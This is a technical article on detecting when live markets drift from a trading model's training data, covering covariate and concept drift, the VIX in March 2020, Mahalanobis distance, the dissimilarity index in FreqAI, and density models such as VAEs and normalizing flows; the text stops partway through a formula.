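# Detecting when live markets have drifted from a trading model's training data, and how the system should respond

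## When live markets stop resembling the training data

A trading model is a statistical model whose output decides what a firm buys and sells. Its developers fit it on past market data and then run it on live data, assuming the two are alike. Markets change, so this assumption sometimes fails. Researchers have built many methods for detecting such changes, and a firm can respond in several ways, from cutting its positions to stopping trading altogether. The firm can lose money by missing a change or by stopping when it didn't need to.

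A hypothetical model is fitted on US share data from 2013 to 2019 and is still trading in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic hits the markets. One of its inputs is the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares over the next 30 days, computed from S&P 500 option prices. The table compares the two periods, using figures from Macrotrends' *VIX Volatility Index*, SIFMA's *The VIX’s Wild Ride* (2020) and Convex Trade's *VIX Index in 2020*.

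| VIX | 2013 to 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | about 14.9 | 57.74 |
| Highest close | 40.74 (2015) | 82.69 (16 March) |
| Lowest close | 9.14 (2017) | 31.99 |

The March average was well above the highest single close in seven years of training data. Other inputs moved too. The S&P 500 fell 12% on 16 March, its third-largest one-day fall on record according to *Current Stock Volatility Unheard Of*. Circuit breakers halted the whole market four times in eight sessions, for 15 minutes each time. The Federal Reserve's *Asset valuation* describes poor liquidity in both share and futures markets, so a model that read the order book was also seeing conditions outside its training data.

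Some well-known firms lost heavily in 2020. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reported that three funds at Renaissance Technologies were down between 20% and 27% by the end of October. Renaissance told clients that its funds relied on "models that are trained on historical data", and that it had hedged too little in the March collapse and too much in the rebound. But the main fund at D.E. Shaw, another quantitative firm, made about 15% over the same ten months.

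### What the model takes in and puts out

At each time t, the model receives a list of numbers, x. These are typically recent returns, measures of volatility and, for faster strategies, features of the order book (the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price), such as the gap between the best bid and the best offer. The model outputs a forecast of the next return, a ranking of shares by attractiveness, or a target position. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025) analyses a market-timing strategy in which the forecast is the position. Its model multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and holds that amount of the market for a month.

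Fitting means choosing the function f that would have forecast best over a window of past data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, write this in the usual way, as the f within some class of models that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(x) − y)²

where y is the return that followed x and the sum runs over the n observations in the window.

That sum does not constrain f where the window holds no data, so the model's forecasts there depend on its form and have no evidence behind them. A decision tree splits its inputs at values inside the training range, so a tree fitted on 2013 to 2019 gives the same forecast for a VIX of 45 as for a VIX of 82, other inputs being equal. A linear model extends its line, so its forecast grows with the VIX.

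### Covariate shift and concept drift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the return that follows. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model receives. It can come from a change in P(X), which describes which inputs occur and how often, or in P(Y|X), which describes which returns follow a given input.

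In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose high volatility has always come with a particular pattern of returns, and volatility then triples. The pattern may still hold, but the model has few or no examples at that level to learn it from. Capponi and colleagues give the example of a stock market whose mix of firms changes while the link between a firm's characteristics and its expected return does not. They add that the damage is worse for models with dozens or hundreds of inputs, because new combinations of inputs are more likely to have no close match in the past.

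In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. A standard market example is a predictor that stops working once other investors learn of it. The signal looks the same, but the return that follows it shrinks. Coqueret and Laguerre looked for such changes by regressing monthly US market returns on economic indicators and past returns over rolling 15-year windows, then running an algorithm that searches for breaks in the coefficients. They found the strongest break in December 1982 and others in November 1963 and January 2002. The dates are approximate because each estimate uses 180 months of data, and the algorithm finds many more breaks when the minimum segment length is shorter.

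In March 2020, both the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), probably changed, though nobody can separate the two changes cleanly. If a model's training data included no VIX readings as high as 80, they provide no estimate of P(Y|X) at that level, so there is no earlier relation to compare with the new one.

### What a monitor of inputs cannot see

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training data an input is. If the score depends only on the input, then the distribution of inputs, P(X), determines the distribution of scores. If P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, changes while P(X) stays the same, the distribution of scores doesn't change, and an alarm based on them goes off no more often than before.

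As a simple example, suppose a predictor X has mean 0 and variance 1, and the next return is 0.1 times X plus noise. A model that has learned the coefficient 0.1 holds a position of 0.1 times X and earns 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per period on average. If the true coefficient flips to −0.1, the model loses 0.01 per period on average, even though no statistic computed from X changes. Coqueret and Laguerre show that with many uncorrelated predictors, the strategy's expected return is linear in the scalar product of the old and new coefficients, so it shrinks as the two sets become less aligned and turns negative when they point in opposite directions.

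Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the same check on 1.37 million consumer loans made over 11 years. Four monitors tracked the loan features and the model's scores, prediction entropy and confidence. When Solozobov distorted the features, the population stability index, a standard measure of change in them, rose by as much as 1.84, compared with a common industry alarm level of 0.2. When Solozobov changed only the link between features and defaults, none of the monitors changed at all in any window. They could not have changed, because all four depend only on the inputs and a fixed model. The result is still a useful warning, because three of the four track the model's output, and a firm might expect those to catch a failing model.

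Tests aimed directly at concept drift can have the same problem. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) checks for concept drift by comparing which inputs mattered most to the model in two halves of a test period, and finds the ranking stable. A stable ranking is evidence about P(Y|X) only if it comes from models fitted separately to each half, because in a fixed model the importance of an input depends only on X.

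Input monitors can still catch concept drift indirectly. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that they rely on the assumption that changes in the inputs often coincide with changes in the relation between the inputs and the target. This assumption is reasonable in a crisis, but much less so for a predictor that fades as competitors copy it.

### One strange day, a strange year and a regime

On 5 August 2024 the VIX jumped by 15.18 points to 38.57. Macroption's *VIX All-Time Highs and Biggest Spikes* lists only one larger one-day rise between 2013 and 2019, on 5 February 2018. For a model trained on that window, the August jump is close to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a single observation unlike the data the model was fitted on. The rest of the year was ordinary, with an average VIX of 15.55.

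In 2022, by contrast, the stream shifted although no single day stood out. Every close lay between 16.60 and 36.45, inside the range of the training data, so checking each day against that range would have found nothing. But the average close was 25.64, while no year in the training window averaged more than 16.67.

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a software library that checks data, separates drift detection, which tests a whole batch, from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores one sample at a time. The two problems need different tools because a batch can pass a drift test and still contain a few dangerous samples, if the ordinary ones outweigh them.

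A regime label is different from an OOD alarm. A regime is a period in which a market behaves in roughly one way, such as calm or crisis, and a regime model assigns each day to one of a fixed set of regimes. A model trained on data from 2013 to 2019 would probably have grouped March 2020 with the turbulent days of 2015 and 2018, because it must assign every day to an existing regime. An OOD alarm indicates that the training data contains nothing like the current market. A model trained on data that included 2008, when the VIX closed as high as 80.86, might label March 2020 a crisis and raise no OOD alarm on volatility.

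A longer data history would not have made the model safe. Models with long histories failed "pretty spectacularly" in the extreme events of 2020, the fund manager Michael Heldmann said in *Model misfires raise questions over training data*.

### Measures of uncertainty and of results

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from market noise that more data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge that suitable data would reduce. Return forecasts have a lot of aleatoric uncertainty; Coqueret and Laguerre note that monthly forecasts from economic indicators mostly explain less than 5% of the variance of returns. A VIX of 82 adds epistemic uncertainty if the model's training data contains no such value. A detector of unfamiliar data should respond to epistemic uncertainty, but this is difficult in practice because both kinds tend to rise in a crisis.

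Two measures describe a strategy's past performance. The Sharpe ratio is its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of its returns. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak in the portfolio's value. A fund that grows from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and recovers has a maximum drawdown of 25%.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends on what counts as a failure, so a score can separate the days of March 2020 from those of 2019 with an AUROC near 1 and still be useless at separating losing days from winning ones.

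### Why markets make this hard

There are few independent observations to train on. Seven years of data contain 84 months, and the US had only three recessions from 1990 to 2016. Capponi and colleagues prove a bound on forecast error that has three parts: how badly the class of models fits the truth, how noisy the estimate is, and how far the training window has drifted from the present. A longer window reduces the noise but tends to increase the drift. They give the example of an investor who fitted a model in mid-1990, just before the August oil shock. After the shock, the old data were misleading, and there were too few new data to replace them. In each of the three recessions, a linear model fitted on the latest 64 months beat a more flexible model fitted on all available history in more than half of the 17 industries they studied.

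Scarcity also slows the obvious remedy for concept drift, which is to watch the model's results. Trading has an advantage over credit here because the return is known as soon as the forecast period ends, but returns are noisy. The best strategy in that study had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33. If its forecasts became worthless and the ratio fell to zero, it would take about (2/0.33)² ≈ 37 months for the average return to be two standard errors below its old level. For a strategy with a monthly ratio of 1, it would take four months.

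Returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves happen far more often than a normal distribution predicts. How unusual a move looks depends on whether the detector adjusts for current volatility. A VIX of 15 implies a daily standard deviation of about 0.94%, which would make the 12% fall of 16 March 2020 a move of nearly 13 standard deviations. But the VIX had closed at 57.83 the session before, implying a daily standard deviation of about 3.6%. On that scale, the fall was 3.3 standard deviations, which is rare but plausible.

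Volatility also clusters, meaning that volatile markets tend to stay volatile for a while, as the Indexology Blog observed that March. Twenty strange days in a row may be a single event, and a statistical test that treats them as independent evidence will greatly overstate the evidence for drift. Researchers can make up for the shortage of real events by imposing artificial shifts on order-book data, though the resulting data are less realistic.

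Finally, other traders adapt, so prices, unlike the weather, change in response to the models used to predict them. Traders copy signals that work, and under stress they sell assets that their competitors also hold. In 2007, quantitative firms sold assets at fire-sale prices to reduce their borrowing, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem*.

### From score to action

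A system that acts on unfamiliar data follows five steps: it receives an input, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold, acts if the score is higher, and eventually returns to normal trading. Solozobov describes a similar sequence for credit and fraud models, in which each alert includes the monitors that triggered it, an estimate of severity and a recommended response. Without that information, the person on duty would see only a statistic above 0.2 and have to guess what to do.

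A crude drift detector could use the VIX as its score and the highest VIX close in the training data, 40.74, as its threshold. It would not have triggered on 28 February 2020, when the VIX closed at 40.11, but it would have by 11 March, when the VIX closed at 53.90.

The response to a drift alarm is chosen separately from the method of detection. The system can shrink its positions or abstain (make no prediction or take no position on that input). Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain. A gate applies the same idea to a whole day, turning the strategy on or off. More drastic steps are to flatten (close every position) or to switch to a fallback policy, a simpler and more cautious rule. A kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones. Each of these responses costs something when the alarm is false and the model would have worked as usual.

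It is easy to neglect how the model returns to trading. If the crude rule restarts the model whenever the VIX closes below 40.74, the model restarts by 14 April, at 37.76, and stops again on 20 April, at 43.83. It then restarts and stops once more on 11 June, at 40.79. Each round trip costs money if the model has to sell and rebuild its positions. A lower restart level, say 20, prevents these repeated stops and restarts. But the VIX did not close below 24.10 from March to July, so the model would stay out of the market for more than four months and miss a rebound in share prices that Bloomberg described as unseen in nine decades.

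## Measuring distance from the training data

An alarm rule that uses only the VIX has a single input, but a trading model may have dozens or hundreds. Its developers therefore need a score for how far today's inputs, taken together, are from those in the training data.

### One feature at a time

The simplest method is to compute a z-score for each feature (each input to the model):

z = (x − m) / s

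A feature's z-score is today's value minus the feature's mean in the training data, divided by its standard deviation in that data. If a share's daily returns averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1% in the training data, a 3% fall has a z-score of −3. The system raises an alarm when any feature's z-score passes a limit, such as 3 in either direction.

This check takes almost no compute, and whoever receives the alarm can see which feature caused it. False alarms become more common as the number of features grows. With 50 independent, normally distributed features, at least one will pass a limit of 3 on about 13% of ordinary days. A limit of 3.7 reduces that to 1%. The formula fails for a feature that never varied in training, because s is zero. A flag for market-wide circuit breakers between 2013 and 2019 is one example. Such features need a separate rule that raises an alarm on any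 change.

A more serious weakness is that z-scores miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two assets, perhaps shares in two large oil companies, have daily returns that average zero, each with a standard deviation of 1%, and a correlation of 0.8. One day both fall 2%, and on another day one rises 1% while the other falls 1%. No z-score on either day is larger than 2, so a limit of 3 flags neither day. But the second day is unusual, because assets this closely correlated rarely end a day two percentage points apart.

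Adding up the squared z-scores doesn't help. The sum is 8 on the first day and only 2 on the second. Stöckl and Hanke (2014) point out in *Financial Applications of the Mahalanobis Distance* that this sum is the same whether two correlated assets move together or apart, although moving apart is much more unusual.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The solution is to measure the day along directions in which the training data are uncorrelated. For two assets with equal volatility, these are the sum of the two returns and the difference between them. With returns in per cent, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, their squared z-scores can be added without counting the same movement twice:

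d = (y₁ + y₂)² / 3.6 + (y₁ − y₂)² / 0.4

When both assets fall 2%, the score is 16 / 3.6 = 4.4. When one rises 1% and the other falls 1%, it is 4 / 0.4 = 10.

| Day | Sum of squared z-scores | d | Share of days with a higher d, if returns are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall 2% | 8 | 4.4 | 11% |
| One rises 1%, the other falls 1% | 2 | 10 | 0.7% |
| Both fall 3% | 18 | 10 | 0.7% |

A day when the two assets move one point in opposite directions is as unusual as a day when both fall three points. If the returns are normally distributed, only 1% of days score above 9.2, and both of these days do.

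For any number of features, the formula is

d = (y − m)′ S⁻¹ (y − m)

where y is the list of today's values, m is the list of their averages in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. Multiplying by the inverse, S⁻¹, has the same effect as the steps above: it divides the squared deviation along each uncorrelated direction by the variance in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of d, though writers on finance usually quote d itself. With a single feature, d is just the squared z-score.

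*Optimal Portfolios in Good and Bad Times* (Chow, Jacquier and colleagues, 1999) illustrates the formula with a scatter plot of two assets. If the assets are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the boundary between usual and unusual days is a circle around the mean. Unequal variances stretch the circle into an ellipse, and correlation tilts the ellipse. If the data are normal, d has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, so statistical tables give the size of the ellipse for any chosen share of outliers.

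Dividing d by the sum of squared z-scores is a quick way to diagnose an alarm. The ratio is 0.56 when both assets fall and 5 when they move apart. A ratio well above 1 means the combination of moves is more unusual than the size of each move.

### From skulls to financial turbulence

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the measure in 1927 to classify human skulls. Chow and colleagues applied the same formula to markets to better estimate risk in a crisis. Ordinary estimates give an uneventful month as much weight as a month full of shocks, so they picked out the unusual months and estimated volatilities and correlations from those alone.

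They scored 129 months of returns, from January 1988 to September 1998, on eight asset classes that served as benchmarks for Harvard's endowment. Their cut-off was 10.22, which a quarter of months should exceed if returns are normally distributed. The score passed the cut-off in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, US shares lost 15.15% and emerging-market shares lost 25.42%. February 1998 did not count as an outlier, even though US shares gained 7.35% and emerging-market shares gained 10.30%.

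September 1998 did count as an outlier, which Chow and colleagues attributed to the combination of returns. US and emerging-market shares rose while other foreign shares fell, and commodities rose along with US shares, although the two usually moved in opposite directions. The size of the returns probably mattered too, since the paper's figures show that foreign bonds and commodities each gained roughly two monthly standard deviations.

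The outlier months had an average volatility of 18.27% a year, against 11.67% for the full sample. Some of that gap arises because the method selects months with large moves. The volatility of a portfolio that looked optimal on the full sample rose from 7.27% to 12.32% under the outlier estimates.

Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, used the score as an index of "financial turbulence". The index spiked during events such as the 1987 crash, the Russian default and the 2008 financial crisis. They found that risky assets earned much less in turbulent periods than in calm ones, and that turbulence typically lasted for weeks. A firm that uses the index should therefore expect alarms in long runs. Trading agents now commonly use the index as a safety switch. *A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System* (Zou, Lou and colleagues,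 2022), for example, describes an agent that stops trading whenever turbulence exceeds its 90th percentile.

### Which past to compare with

Kritzman and Li estimated m and S from their whole sample, according to *The Turbulence Index*, a blog post by the software vendor Portfolio Optimizer. A score for 1987 would therefore depend on data that traders did not yet have. The post recomputes the index each week from April 2009 to March 2022, using only earlier returns on seven asset classes. The index still spiked in the August 2011 sell-off and in the pandemic, and stayed high for a couple of weeks after each spike. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a chart with no formal test.

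A rolling window like this removes the look-ahead, but it measures distance from the recent past. The natural reference for a deployed model is the data it was fitted on. After a year of crisis, a rolling window contains mostly crisis days, so its score falls back to normal. If nobody has refitted the trading model, the market is still as far from the model's training data as it was on the first day of the crisis.

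Stöckl and Hanke estimated means and covariances from daily returns in 2004 to 2006 and used them as a fixed reference to score each day of 2007 and 2008. Their portfolio held shares, bonds, real estate and commodities, and they weighted the score by the size of each holding, so that unusual behaviour in a small position counted for less. They scaled the score to average 1 on ordinary days, with a band of one standard deviation from 0.16 to 1.84. Scores above the band became more frequent from the second half of 2007. In January 2008, eight months before Lehman Brothers failed, the score rose above the band repeatedly within a short time. Around the failure, even the 30-day average was outside the band.

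A firm might want a daily score of the market's distance from the training data as well as a test that compares whole samples. A test for a structural break needs many observations from after the change, while the distance is already high on the first unusual day. One high score could reflect a single strange day, however, so a run of high scores is better evidence of drift.

### Too few days, fat tails and mixed regimes

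The formula assumes that the developers know S, but in practice they estimate it, and small errors in S can cause large errors in d. In the two-asset example, the day of opposite moves scores 2 / (1 − correlation). If the estimated correlation is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the score doubles from 10 to 20. With 60 days of data and a true correlation of 0.8, estimates between about 0.69 and 0.88 would not be unusual, and these give scores from about 6 to 17.

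The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose a model has 50 normally distributed features and its developers estimate S from 100 days of data. A new day from exactly the same market will then score 104 on average instead of 50. The 99% point of the chi-square distribution is 76, so the system would raise alarms on most ordinary days. With seven years of daily data, the average score is 51.5 and the problem nearly disappears.

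Chow and colleagues suggest having at least twice as many observations as assets. The example with 100 days meets that rule exactly, so the rule is too lax for an alarm. They also mention factor models, which describe the covariances with fewer numbers. If there are fewer observations than features, S has no inverse. Some software substitutes a generalised inverse, which gives an answer but can hide a serious fault, because movement in a direction where the training data never varied adds nothing to the score, however large the movement.

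Fat tails cause a different error. Suppose the two assets in the example follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common stand-in for fat-tailed returns, with the same volatilities and correlation. Then 3.2% of days score above 9.2, compared with 1% under a normal distribution, and the score that only 1% of days exceed is 18. A score of at least 10, like that of the day of opposite moves, occurs about one day in 36 instead of about one day in 150.

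Moderate cut-offs have the opposite problem and flag too few days. In the same example, only 18% of days exceed the level that 25% should. Similarly, Chow and colleagues found that 20.9% of their months passed the 25% cut-off. Stöckl and Hanke note that the distance suits any distribution whose contours are ellipses, so the ranking of days by score remains valid with fat tails. The chi-square table becomes inaccurate, however, so developers should set the cut-off using the scores of past days that they left out when estimating m and S.

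An ellipse describes the training data poorly if they contain several regimes. If shares and bonds had a correlation of 0.8 for half the training period and −0.8 for the other half, the overall correlation would be zero. The distance then couldn't flag any combination of moves as unusual, even one that would be extraordinary in the current regime. The correlation can also depend on the direction of the market. In monthly returns from 1970 to 2008, US and non-US shares had a correlation of −17% when both did unusually well and +76% when both did unusually badly, according to a summary of Kritzman and Li's paper by the asset manager Alpha Architect. The Mahalanobis distance uses a single correlation, so it gives a joint rise the same score as a joint fall of equal size from the mean.

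Chow and colleagues derived their cut-off by assuming a single normal distribution, then modelled returns as a mixture of two. They called this a "minor contradiction", which is fair for estimating crisis risk, but it matters more for an alarm. Estimating m and S separately for each regime and using the smallest distance could address this, but crises are short and provide little data. Chow and colleagues had 27 outlier months from which to estimate a matrix with 36 distinct entries.

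### Distance to the nearest training day

Nearest-neighbour measures avoid the ellipse altogether. They look for the training day most like today and measure how far away it is.

Consider a model with one feature, a central bank's interest rate, which was close to 0% for half the training period and close to 5% for the other half. The mean and standard deviation are both about 2.5%. A rate of 2.5% gets a Mahalanobis score of about zero, the lowest possible, although no training day had a rate anywhere near it. A rate of 5%, which is common in the training data, gets a score of about 1. The distance to the nearest training day orders the two rates correctly, because it is about 2.5 percentage points for the 2.5% rate and almost zero for the 5% rate.

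The Dissimilarity Index (DI) turns this into a number without units:

DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

In the interest-rate example, half of all pairs of training days have rates 5 percentage points apart and the other half have almost identical rates, so the average distance is about 2.5 points. A new rate of 2.5% has a DI of about 1, and a new rate of 5% has a DI near 0.

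The index comes from geography. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021), Meyer and Pebesma addressed models that are fit to measurements from some places and then applied to a whole map. Some places on the map are unlike any that the researchers sampled. The index marks the area where the data support the model's predictions, which Meyer and Pebesma call the model's area of applicability. One example in the accompanying software predicts how many species live in different parts of Chile.

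The software's code, *Calculate Dissimilarity Index of training data*, by Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, first rescales every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies each feature by its importance in the fitted model, so an unusual value counts more in a feature the model relies on. It then computes the distances and divides them by the average.

The code also sets the cut-off from the training data. It calculates a DI for each training point, using only points outside its own cross-validation fold (the group that developers hold back together when testing the model). The cut-off is either the 75th percentile of these DIs plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, or the highest DI, whichever is lower.

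Market volatility is usually similar from one day to the next, so if the folds are random days, almost every training day has a close match in another fold. This makes the training DIs very small and the cut-off too strict for live data. Holding back whole months or quarters gives a more accurate estimate of how far a new period tends to be from the old ones.

A day can also have a low DI when it resembles only one day in the training data. If the data include a single flash crash, the next crash may have a close neighbour and therefore a low DI, although the model has learned from only one example. Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher therefore offer a second measure, the local point density, which is the number of training points within the cut-off distance.

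### The Dissimilarity Index in a trading bot

FreqAI is the machine-learning module of Freqtrade, an open-source cryptocurrency trading bot. According to the official documentation (*FreqAI*), the module fits a model for each trading pair, refits it regularly during live trading, and can remove outliers from both the training data and the live inputs. It can detect these outliers with the dissimilarity index (DI), among other methods. The user chooses a cut-off, and FreqAI computes the DI of each new input before the strategy uses the prediction. If the DI exceeds the cut-off, FreqAI flags the prediction as unreliable. The strategy can then ignore it and open no trade. If the strategy also needs a valid prediction to sell, the flag leaves existing positions open.

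One of Freqtrade's sample strategies for the module uses a cut-off of 0.9 and a 15-day training window. With so short a window, market data counts as unfamiliar if it is unlike the past fortnight's. An ordinary busy day after two quiet weeks could therefore have a high DI, while a crash no longer counts as unfamiliar once the bot has refitted its model on a few hours of it.

There is little evidence on whether any of this helps. *FreqAI* (Caulk, Törnquist and colleagues, 2022) lists outlier detection among the module's features but does not test whether rejecting predictions improves trading results.

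### Which space to measure in

Every distance depends on how the developers represent the inputs. In raw units, a feature with large numbers dominates. The VIX can move by 10 points in a day while a daily return moves by 0.01, so the ordinary straight-line distance between two days would come almost entirely from the VIX. Rescaling every feature to the same standard deviation fixes this, but if ten of a model's twelve features are versions of recent momentum, momentum then accounts for ten-twelfths of the squared distance on an average day. The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on units and corrects for correlation between features. However, it also magnifies tiny differences between nearly identical features, and those differences may just be data errors.

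The DI weights features by their importance to the model, so the score better reflects what the model uses. But it can miss changes in features the model learned to ignore. For example, a measure of funding stress might have had no importance in seven calm years of training data. Its weight would then be near zero, and it could reach an extreme without raising the score.

For a neural network, developers can measure distance between the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way from input to forecast. This is useful because the network has already combined hundreds of raw inputs into a smaller set that matters for its forecast. Carpentries Incubator's *OOD detection*, a set of teaching materials, describes this approach with both straight-line and Mahalanobis distances. It warns that the method needs a network with meaningful internal features and that the distances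 can be slow to compute.

A network's internal features may lack the information that makes an input unusual. Many networks contain units that level off at a maximum. If such a unit reaches its maximum at a VIX of 40, its output is practically the same at a VIX of 82, and the measured distance between the two days shrinks or vanishes. A decision tree has the same problem beyond the range of its training data. Developers who use internal features should therefore also check the raw inputs.

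### When every day is about equally far away

With many features, a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its average neighbour. *Nearest Neighbors*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that fixed-radius searches become less effective in high dimensions.

The effect on the DI is easy to calculate for independent, normally distributed features. The table uses 7,200 training points, which is 15 days of prices at three-minute intervals. It shows the typical DI of a new point from the same distribution as the training data. Such a point should raise no alarm.

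| Number of features | Typical DI of an ordinary new point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |

A cut-off of 0.9 is extremely loose with two features, but with 1,000 it would reject most ordinary inputs. Freqtrade advertises support for more than 10,000 features. Real market features are strongly correlated, so 1,000 of them may behave like a few dozen independent ones, but a cut-off copied from someone else's strategy is still close to meaningless.

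The Mahalanobis distance suffers from dilution too. With 1,000 independent features, an ordinary day scores 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. If one feature moves five standard deviations from its mean, it adds about 25 to the score, well within the usual variation. That feature's z-score would show the move at once, so it is useful to run z-scores alongside any combined measure.

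Reducing the number of features before measuring distance restores some contrast, but the standard method can remove the signal. Principal component analysis, which FreqAI offers as an option, replaces the features with a few uncorrelated combinations, usually those that vary most. In the example of the two correlated assets, the combination that varies most is the sum of the returns. If the developers keep only that one, the day both assets fall 2% still scores 4.4, but the day they move apart scores zero. A safer approach is to compute a separate distance for each small group of related features, such as volatility measures or order-book features. This produces more scores to monitor, so each needs a higher cut-off to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

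## Density models and the model's own uncertainty

Distance scores compare today's inputs with a reference point, such as the training average or the nearest training day. A density model instead estimates how common inputs like today's were in the training data. Its developers fit a function p(x) that is high where training days cluster and low where there are few of them. The OOD score is

score = −log p(x)

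so the rarest inputs get the highest scores.

If p(x) is a single normal distribution, this score is half the Mahalanobis score d plus a constant, so the two rank days in the same order. Density models help when p(x) can take more flexible shapes. For the interest rate that was always near 0% or near 5%, a density with two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, gives a rate of 5% a score of 0.2 and a rate of 2.5% a score of 49.5. It correctly ranks 2.5% as more unusual, which the Mahalanobis distance does not.

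### A variational autoencoder, step by step

With dozens of features, nobody can place the peaks by hand, so developers use neural networks. A variational autoencoder (VAE) contains two of them and handles each input x as follows:

1. The encoder network turns x into a short code, z. For each number in the code, it outputs a mean m and a variance v.
2. The software draws a code at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
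3. The decoder network turns the code into a predicted value for every feature, with a margin of error.
4. The reconstruction term measures how badly that prediction fits the real x. It is −log p(x|z), averaged over draws of z.
5. The penalty term measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For each number in the code, it is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v).

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the sum of the two terms. The same sum is the score on live data, since it is an upper bound on the VAE's −log p(x). The penalty keeps the codes close together. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without it, the encoder could give each input its own narrow spot far from all the others.

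For example, the simplest VAE for the two oil shares with a correlation of 0.8 has a code of one number, which represents the move the shares have in common. The decoder multiplies the code by 0.894 to predict each return, with an error variance of 0.2. The best encoder sets m to 0.497 times the sum of the returns and v to 0.111.

| Day | Code (m) | Decoder's prediction | Reconstruction term | Penalty | Score |
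|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall 2% | −1.99 | Both fall 1.78% | 0.92 | 2.63 | 3.55 |
| One rises 1%, the other falls 1% | 0 | Neither moves | 5.67 | 0.65 | 6.33 |
| Both fall 8% | −7.95 | Both fall 7.11% | 4.62 | 32.26 | 36.88 |

In this simple case the score is exactly half of d plus 1.33. The day the shares move in opposite directions scores higher than the day both fall 2%, because a code for the common move cannot represent opposite moves.

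The last row shows a weakness of using reconstruction error alone, which is a common shortcut. By that measure, a day when both shares fall 8% looks more familiar than a day when they move one point in opposite directions. The decoder reproduces the crash fairly well because it is an extreme version of a familiar pattern, and only the penalty term shows how extreme it is. The trading system FineFT uses autoencoders to choose between policies.

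A normalizing flow gives the likelihood exactly. It uses a reversible function f to turn x into numbers that follow a standard normal distribution, and then applies the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

On the right, p(f(x)) is the standard normal density. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Taking the sum and difference of the two returns and dividing each by its standard deviation is a one-step flow, and its correction term is 0.51 everywhere. In practice, flows chain many nonlinear steps, and the correction varies from input to input.

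### When unfamiliar data gets a high likelihood

The obvious rule, raising an alarm when the likelihood is low, can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. On average, the flow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The average −log p(x) was 2.389 bits per pixel value for the house numbers and 3.464 for the animals and vehicles, where lower means more likely. A VAE and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel had the same problem.

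Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. The effect was also not symmetric, as a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

A normal distribution with many dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose each day is described by 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every feature is 0. A day's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 100 squared features, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. Nearly all days therefore lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density in the shell,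 but fewer than one day in ten trillion falls within even half that distance of the centre.

So the "most likely" day is one on which all 100 features equal their averages, which never happens in a working market. But it could easily happen when a data feed fails and the software fills in each missing value with the training average. The score then drops to its lowest possible level just as the model loses its inputs.

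A quiet market has a similar effect. If the standard deviation of every feature halves, the average squared distance falls from 100 to 25, and the average score falls by 37.5. An alarm triggered only by high scores would then go off less often, although the market has changed drastically. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their photograph results the same way. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the training images but vary less, so they sit inside the training data. Making images greyer, which reduces the variation, raised the likelihood.

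Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, use a formula that shows when this happens. If P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and the model has learned P perfectly, then

average log-likelihood on P − average log-likelihood on Q = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

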